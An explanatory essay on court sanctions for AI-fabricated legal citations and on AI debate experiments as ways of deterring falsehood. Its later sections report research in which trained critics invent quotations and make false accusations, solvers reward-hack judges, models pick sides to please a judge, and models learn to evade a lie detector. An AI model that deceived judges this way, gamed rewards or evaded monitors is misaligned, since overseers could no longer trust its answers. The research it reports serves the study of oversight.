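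### From a shared $5,000 fine to removal from the case

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. The brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers supplied apparent copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. One of the claimant's lawyers testified that he had thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own", according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

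*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such decisions, records that Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel found bad faith, largely because they had defended the fake opinions, and wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted the truth early.

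Rule 11, the American federal rule on court filings, limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the offender and others in a similar position. Some observers expected the publicity to provide much of that deterrence. Willison (2025), who had written about the case at the time, recalled hoping it would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, and called that hope naive.

The High Court of Justice heard two English cases together in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough* (2025), usually called *Ayinde v Haringey*. In the first, a trainee barrister named Sarah Forey cited five non-existent cases for a man seeking temporary housing from a London council. The council's solicitor could not find them, and the number given for one belonged to a decision about a charity's business rates. He asked for copies, and a month later he received a reply, drafted by Forey,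 that described the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered Forey and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each.

In the High Court's later view, Forey had either cited the fakes deliberately or used AI and then falsely denied it. Either would be contempt of court, but the judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. They referred her to her regulator.

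In the second case, a claim for £89.4 million, a solicitor relied on legal research that his own client had done using AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One fake decision bore the name of the judge dealing with the application. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not realised this, and observed that a deliberate attempt to mislead the judge "was always going to fail".

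Professional bodies had already published many warnings about AI, and the High Court concluded that guidance alone was insufficient. It also thought that public criticism alone would rarely be enough, and warned that its leniency towards Forey was not a precedent. But carelessness is not enough for contempt, which requires that a person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. The judgment mentions one barrister who went to prison for 12 months after deliberately arranging for a fake authority to reach a court, without using AI.

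Seven weeks later, Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, ruled in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). Matthew Reeves, a partner at a large law firm defending a prisons official, had used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions and had not checked any of the citations. William Cranford signed and filed the motions, and William Lunsford, who led the team, let his name appear on them. Neither checked the citations or knew that Reeves had used AI. Two years earlier, the firm had warned its lawyers about invented material. It also gave them access to good legal databases.

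Manasco reviewed earlier cases, in which courts had mostly imposed fines of $500 to $5,000. She concluded that neither fines nor embarrassment had worked, because otherwise "there would not be so many cases to cite." She reprimanded the three lawyers publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar authorities. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases.

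The firm pointed out that real decisions supported the same legal points. Manasco called this luck and refused to reduce the sanctions, since doing so would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of the law to skip checking their citations. She had to rely on the court's inherent powers, partly because the duty of candour forbids only knowing falsehoods. Those powers require bad faith or something equivalent, and she held that such extreme recklessness qualified. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* questioned whether severe public sanctions of this kind were the right response.

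### Penalties and rules in 2026

Some penalties have since become much heavier. The largest total penalty in an American case involving a lawyer is $110,204, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It comes from two orders in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court found that removing the fake cases but keeping the legal claims they supported was a cover-up, not a correction. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

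In October, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case. Payments like this give opponents a financial reason to check citations, unlike fines paid to the court.

Other courts have remained lenient. The Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers in November. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for an "astonishing number" of wrong and invented citations.

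Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who submitted fake citations had still won their cases because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use throughout its courts but decided against it.

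### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A case can qualify even if the judge only gave a warning, but the list leaves out fakes that no court discussed.

The list had 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. It reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December. Based on the later totals, the list grew by an average of about five cases a day throughout 2026, so the pace seems to have levelled off, although it also depends on how quickly people find and report the decisions.

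The United States accounts for 1,492 of the cases in the October total. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of these, and 587 involved a lawyer. Vaquill counted the lawyer cases by year:

| Year | American cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

Only 158 of the 587 lawyer cases (27%) have a recorded payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment was $3,000. These payments include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. The database records a professional sanction in 116 cases.

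### Failed deterrence or growing use

The number of filings with fabricated citations could rise even if sanctions were working. Manasco nevertheless took the number of cases as evidence that fines and embarrassment had failed, and Liu and colleagues similarly contrasted the growing number of filings with the prediction that sanctions would make people careful.

Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 2% of them contain a fabricated citation, and courts catch half of those, which gives 100 cases. If the number of AI-assisted documents then grows tenfold while sanctions halve the share with a fabricated citation, and courts still catch half, there will be 500 cases. The number of cases rises fivefold even though sanctions have made people more careful.

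Some evidence suggests that AI use in litigation is growing. A study reported in Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) found that the share of civil cases brought by non-prisoners without a lawyer rose from 11% to 16.8% in five years. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports a 49% rise in self-represented employment suits in one year and attributes the wider surge to AI tools. These increases are far smaller than the fifteenfold rise in fabricated-citation cases involving lawyers between 2024 and 2025. But the number of documents that lawyers draft with AI may have grown much faster than the number of lawsuits.

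Detection may have improved as well. In 2022, an opponent who could not find a cited case might have blamed a typing error, but would now suspect AI. But nobody knows how many fakes go unnoticed, so the database can't provide a rate of fakes per filing.

To measure that rate, researchers could take a random sample of filings from each month and check every citation, whether or not anyone had objected to it. After *Johnson v. Dunn* began, the law firm hired another firm to do a similar check of its lawyers' past work. A team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no more fabrications. Software could do a first pass, but people would have to confirm the results. Only 41% of the passages flagged by Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 agent were planted errors.

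The researchers would also need to know which filings people had drafted with AI, and with which model, or they might mistake better chatbots for better habits among lawyers. If the share of AI-assisted filings with fabricated citations fell faster after a severe ruling than in similar courts without one, that would be evidence of deterrence. If AI use grew but that share stayed the same, the sanctions would have made no visible difference.

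Nobody appears to have done this, or to have measured whether fined lawyers reoffend less often than lawyers who were only warned. Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* proposes that the federal judiciary publish totals of the sanctions it imposes. Those totals would help researchers compare penalties but would leave out fabricated citations that nobody caught.

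### Penalising someone who does not know

The break-even formula assumes that speakers know their statement is false. Most people who file fabricated citations seem not to know, which makes them careless rather than dishonest. A fine may still persuade them to check their citations.

Checking citations is worthwhile for a lawyer if it costs less than the expected penalty for not checking. To estimate that penalty, the lawyer multiplies the chance that the document contains a fake by the chance that a fake would be exposed and by the size of the penalty. Suppose it takes an hour, worth $300, to check 20 citations, and an opponent would expose a fake nine times in ten. If the penalty is $3,000, the lawyer should check if they think the chance of a fake is more than 11%. If the penalty is $110,000, they should check if they think the chance is more than 0.3%.

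Lawyers who are certain that ChatGPT cannot invent cases have no reason to check for invented ones, however large the penalty. If they knew how often GPT-5.1 invented cases, they would check even to avoid a smaller penalty. Informing lawyers about the risk may therefore achieve more than raising the fine, at least for those who have not heard of it.

This explanation only partly fits the lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Reeves had been warned repeatedly, while Cranford and Lunsford had less reason to suspect fake citations because they assumed their colleague had checked them. Punishing all three gives lawyers a reason to check work they sign, even when they trust the person who wrote it.

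A penalty can also lead a lawyer to check citations in the wrong way. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ordered the lawyer Raja Rajan to pay a $2,500 sanction for citing fake cases from ChatGPT. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief* (2026) reports that a year later he filed another brief written by a chatbot, after asking a second chatbot to verify the citations.

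Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* reports that Rajan asked for a "modest deterrent penalty" of $950 because he had already paid more than $73,500 in sanctions. The judge fined him $5,000. His case shows that a fine can fail to deter a lawyer, but not how often that happens, because lawyers who became careful after a first fine do not appear in the database again.

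Once an opponent says that a case doesn't exist, the lawyer has a reason to check and can't claim ignorance for long. Defending the fake after that may well be a lie, which the threat of a heavier penalty can deter as it can other lies. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits both indicated in 2026 that the lawyers before them might have received lighter sanctions if they had been more candid. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the error. Lawyers who admit errors may also have made milder ones, so candour may not explain the whole difference.

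People without lawyers may be unable to check citations even if they want to. Many American decisions are available only through expensive databases, whereas Canada has a free national one. Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising sanctions without improving access, people representing themselves may give up using AI altogether. That would reduce fake citations but also take away help from people who cannot afford a lawyer.

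## Debates between people and between AI models

Anyone can look up whether a court decision exists, but the judge in a debate may have little evidence beyond what the two sides say. Most debate experiments test only whether the honest side wins, not whether it wins because it refutes the lie or whether debaters then lie less.

### Revealed pixels and quoted stories

Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018, using pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw each picture, but the judge, a small image-recognition program, did not. One debater had to name the right digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six, and the judge then chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better.

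With six random pixels and no debate, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With debate, the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. It won 74.4% of the time when the liar did not have to commit and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. A liar who hasn't committed to a story can adapt to whatever the honest side reveals, as a driver could if he heard the camera footage described before he testified.

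The rules did not allow false pixels, so the liar could only choose real ones that gave the wrong impression, and the honest side could only respond by revealing others. A 5 could often pass for an 8, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest side couldn't show a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

Human debaters have more ways to mislead, such as the evasive answers and obfuscated arguments in OpenAI's physics debates.

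Many later experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters read a short story that the judge never sees, and quote passages from it. The transcript marks the quotations that come from the story, so a debater can't pass off an invented one as genuine. When Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate this way, judges were more accurate than in a "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with AI debaters, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

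Part of this gain came from the judge seeing evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the story. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge, the debates did not consistently beat a judge working alone.

A genuine quotation can also be used to support a doubtful reading. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a story is travelling together. One debater says the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character saying, "We can have all the babies we want." The other says the family want to make money, and quotes the grandfather boasting about a hundred million dollars. Both debaters insist the story explicitly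 states their answer, but neither quotation gives a reason for the trip.

Even so, a judge who hears both sides is better protected than one who hears a single adviser. In Arnesen and colleagues' tests, an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with a single adviser 72% of the time. Half the advisers defended a wrong answer, so even if the judge agreed with every honest adviser, it also agreed with 44% of the dishonest ones. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an earlier AI judge that agreed with the adviser about 90% of the time. If half of those advisers were also wrong, the judge agreed with at least 80% of the dishonest ones.

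### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 human judges and a range of AI judges. They chose scientific and technical topics that few people know well. One question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges answered before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

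Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged alone, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in a separate group who questioned a single adviser.

This is fairly good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but weak evidence that the honest side usually wins. The false side won 42% of the debates. The group had only about 90 people, so the true accuracy after a debate could be from roughly 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the adviser group, so it had more room to improve.

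When the researchers pooled several people's answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another afterwards added nothing. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident.

AI judges had less consistent results. The table shows accuracy for judges that the researchers had not told what to believe.

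| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Debate can easily make a judge who is already right 85% of the time less accurate, because the liar has many more right answers to overturn than the honest side has errors to correct.

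In another test, the researchers told each AI judge what to believe about the topic, put the judges on panels of three, and let them confer after the debate. When all three were copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. On panels of different models, these figures were 19% and 26%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for identical models could challenge the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. However, the mistaken judges were following beliefs the researchers had given them, so the result shows how errors spread through a group more than how well lies survive refutation.

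### How much refutation contributes

In a debate, the judge hears both sides, and each side can answer the other. To separate these effects, Arnesen and colleagues showed a judge speeches from two advisers who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap between a single adviser and a debate, so most of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides and little from refutation. However, the debaters were small models, with eight billion parameters, and may have been bad at refuting arguments.

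*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a clearer benefit from criticism. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic could agree with the solution, so neither copy had to defend a position it rejected. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal and could help only by assessing the solution.

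The researchers tried five pairings of debaters and judges. In three of them, adding a critic made the judge more accurate, mainly because the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of right solutions the judge rejected hardly changed. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser did not produce the same gain.

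In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. Those critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges did less of their own checking when a critic was present. One judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to show which problem mattered more, because both occurred in each of these two.

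In the three successful pairings, argument after the first objection rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so one independent check accounted for nearly all of the debate's effect. The wrong solutions were mostly honest mistakes, however, and a liar who could explain away the first objection would be a harder test.

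### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

A debater assigned the wrong answer may think it is right. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what models believed before they debated. They used questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times and then in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a stable answer, which they treated as its belief. The models then argued both for and against their beliefs before a weaker AI judge.

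All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but their arguments against their beliefs seemed better written. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments by the same debater without knowing which one matched the debater's belief. It generally preferred the argument against the belief, and found it clearer and more relevant for all four models. The arguments against the debaters' beliefs also tended to give more evidence and attack the other side more.

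Carro and colleagues (2025) suggest that arguing against one's own belief may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for AI. They also think the persuasiveness result supports the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

That support is weak, because the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs. Depending on the format, the judge picked the same side of a given question 78% to 86% of the time, whichever models were debating and however they argued. If AI models tend to agree about moral questions, a debater arguing for its own belief is usually arguing for the judge's belief too. When the debaters took turns, the judge also tended to favour the second speaker, a bias unrelated to honesty.

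### Why assigned lies cannot show deterrence

When experimenters assign sides, they decide how often debaters lie. If one debater in every round must defend a false answer, the share of debaters defending false answers stays the same whether they win 1% of the time or 90%.

The honest side's win rate gives some idea of how often a debater would lie if it could choose, but that also depends on how well the debater can predict which lies will win. In the digit experiment, the liar won on about 111 of every 1,000 pictures. A debater free to choose but unable to identify these pictures would never lie, since lying would win about 11% of the time and honesty about half the time against an equally strong opponent. But the program that played the liar could test moves on a copy of the judge. A debater with that ability and a free choice could lie about those 111 pictures and tell the truth about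 the other 889. The honest side's 88.9% win rate is therefore consistent both with no lying and with lying in one game out of nine.

The margin is much smaller with human judges. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the false side won 42% of the time, so a debater who could choose sides would lose only about eight percentage points by lying. A debater even moderately good at spotting topics on which people are easily fooled could do better by lying about those topics and telling the truth about the rest.

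In part of the 2025 experiment on beliefs, the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with the model, then asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side they could expect the judge to prefer, but rarely switched when they got no description of the judge. Nobody can say which side of a moral dilemma is true, but a debater that picks its side this way would also abandon a true answer if it expected the judge to prefer a false one.

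Free choice also makes experiments harder to run, because two truthful debaters may have nothing to argue about. Carro and colleagues (2026) worried that their debaters would make the same case in different words, since developers had trained the model to be truthful. They therefore told each debater to keep to a line of argument that matched its assigned answer.

### Training debaters to win

Training can change how debaters behave, so it offers a more direct test of deterrence. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model to debate copies of itself on the story questions and to increase the judge's confidence in whichever side it was defending. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, while training a lone adviser to be more persuasive did not improve accuracy. However, one debater had to defend the wrong answer in every round, so debaters could become better at arguing without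 becoming more honest.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the first debater choose its answer. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) trains a model using rewards from an AI judge. Reward hacking means learning to get high rewards without doing the task well, for example by persuading the judge to accept wrong answers.

In their version of debate, a solver answers a competition mathematics problem and a critic writes a short reply. A weaker AI model then votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. A single model learns to play both roles. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

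When the solver trained without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising, because it had learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong solutions. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Preventing the fall in accuracy mattered more than raising the peak, because developers who lack the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

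Most wrong answers to mathematics problems are mistakes, so these figures are weak evidence about lying. The researchers came closer to testing deterrence when they instructed the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. At first it obeyed, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." As training went on, it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver without the instruction.

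This fits the definition of deterrence for a trained model, since deliberate falsehoods became rarer because they earned less reward than correct answers. But the critic was not the only cause, because the solver also abandoned the instruction when there was only a judge. The critic mainly helped prevent the later decline in accuracy. Abandoning an instruction to give wrong answers may also be easier than giving up a habit of lying learned in earlier training, which Kenton and colleagues did not test.

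### What the critic learned

The same training made the critic less candid. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and object only to important flaws. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, and it quibbled over ambiguous wording when it had no stronger objection. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it.

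The break-even formula explains why. A critic who faces a correct solution has almost no chance of winning honestly, like the driver who ran the red light. Because there is no penalty beyond the round, the critic loses nothing by making a false accusation, even if the judge sees through it. Rewarding the critic for agreeing with correct solutions might help, but Kenton and colleagues found in early tests that debates allowing a draw did no better than training without a critic.

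Limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words worked better. Without a limit, the critic's replies became much longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually lead to this kind of exploitation unless the rules restrict the players. But a critic with only 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Letting the solver reply also helped the weakened judge, although the solver's replies became accusatory too.

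A parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, had similarly mixed results. Solvers became more accurate, but critics learned to win with spurious objections. An AI debate can therefore produce better answers even if one debater is learning to mislead the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the correct answers, to find out what limited their performance. A critic rewarded for judging whether solutions were right learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for persuading the AI judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. A critic that is better at finding errors may therefore do little to raise the chance that a lie is exposed if the judge resists correction or rules inconsistently.

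Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), imitated training by generating many answers and keeping those that did best. For each of 28 problems, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each, and 20 replies to each critique. On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this, and picking the most damaging critiques had no clear further benefit.

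In Kenton and colleagues' early tests, by contrast, training with a critic that never changed worked no better than training without one. The two results may be compatible. A solver that trains for a long time against an unchanging critic can learn what the critic misses, but picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions gives it little chance to do so. Arcadia Alignment's sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from better critiques.

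To save money, the researchers also gave their critics no private space to think, so a critic would often announce several flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one. By then the judge had reason to doubt the critic and might ignore the real flaw, a problem that would be familiar in court.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave studied deliberate falsehoods more directly in an experiment with lie detectors. They built about 65,000 examples in which a chatbot had information it could either report or hide. In one, a chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the chatbot knows that its app recommended unsuitable content to children. In the truthful answer, the chatbot admits this, and in the lie, it says everything has been normal.

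The detector checked the model's internal activity for signs of lying instead of relying on a judge's reading of the answer. Undetected lies received a higher reward than the truth, so a model could gain by learning to evade the detector.

The table gives three results from the two training methods described earlier.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught in the original data | Lies among the trained model's answers |
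|---|---|---|
| Trying several answers | 95% | 8% |
| Trying several answers | 57% | 93% |
| Learning from fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

As the detector got worse, lying rose abruptly in models that could try several answers, but only gradually in models that learned from fixed pairs.

Cundy and Gleave could raise the share of lies the detector caught from about 68% to 91% by letting it wrongly flag 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1%.

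The result also depended on how strongly training penalised the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, which was fairly honest. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies under a weak penalty, while a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught 91% of lies.

Deterrence, in the sense used here, does not explain all of this honesty. With the weaker detector and a strong penalty, an undetected lie still earned more than the truth, but the model stayed honest because training did not let it change enough to exploit this. A developer who saw only the low rate of lying might credit the detector and be surprised when longer or less constrained training made the model dishonest.

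The detector still rated many lies from models that had learned to evade it as more suspicious than truthful answers, though not suspicious enough to flag. A stricter threshold could have caught these lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training, so that developers can check whether a model has become honest or has only adapted to the detector it trained with.
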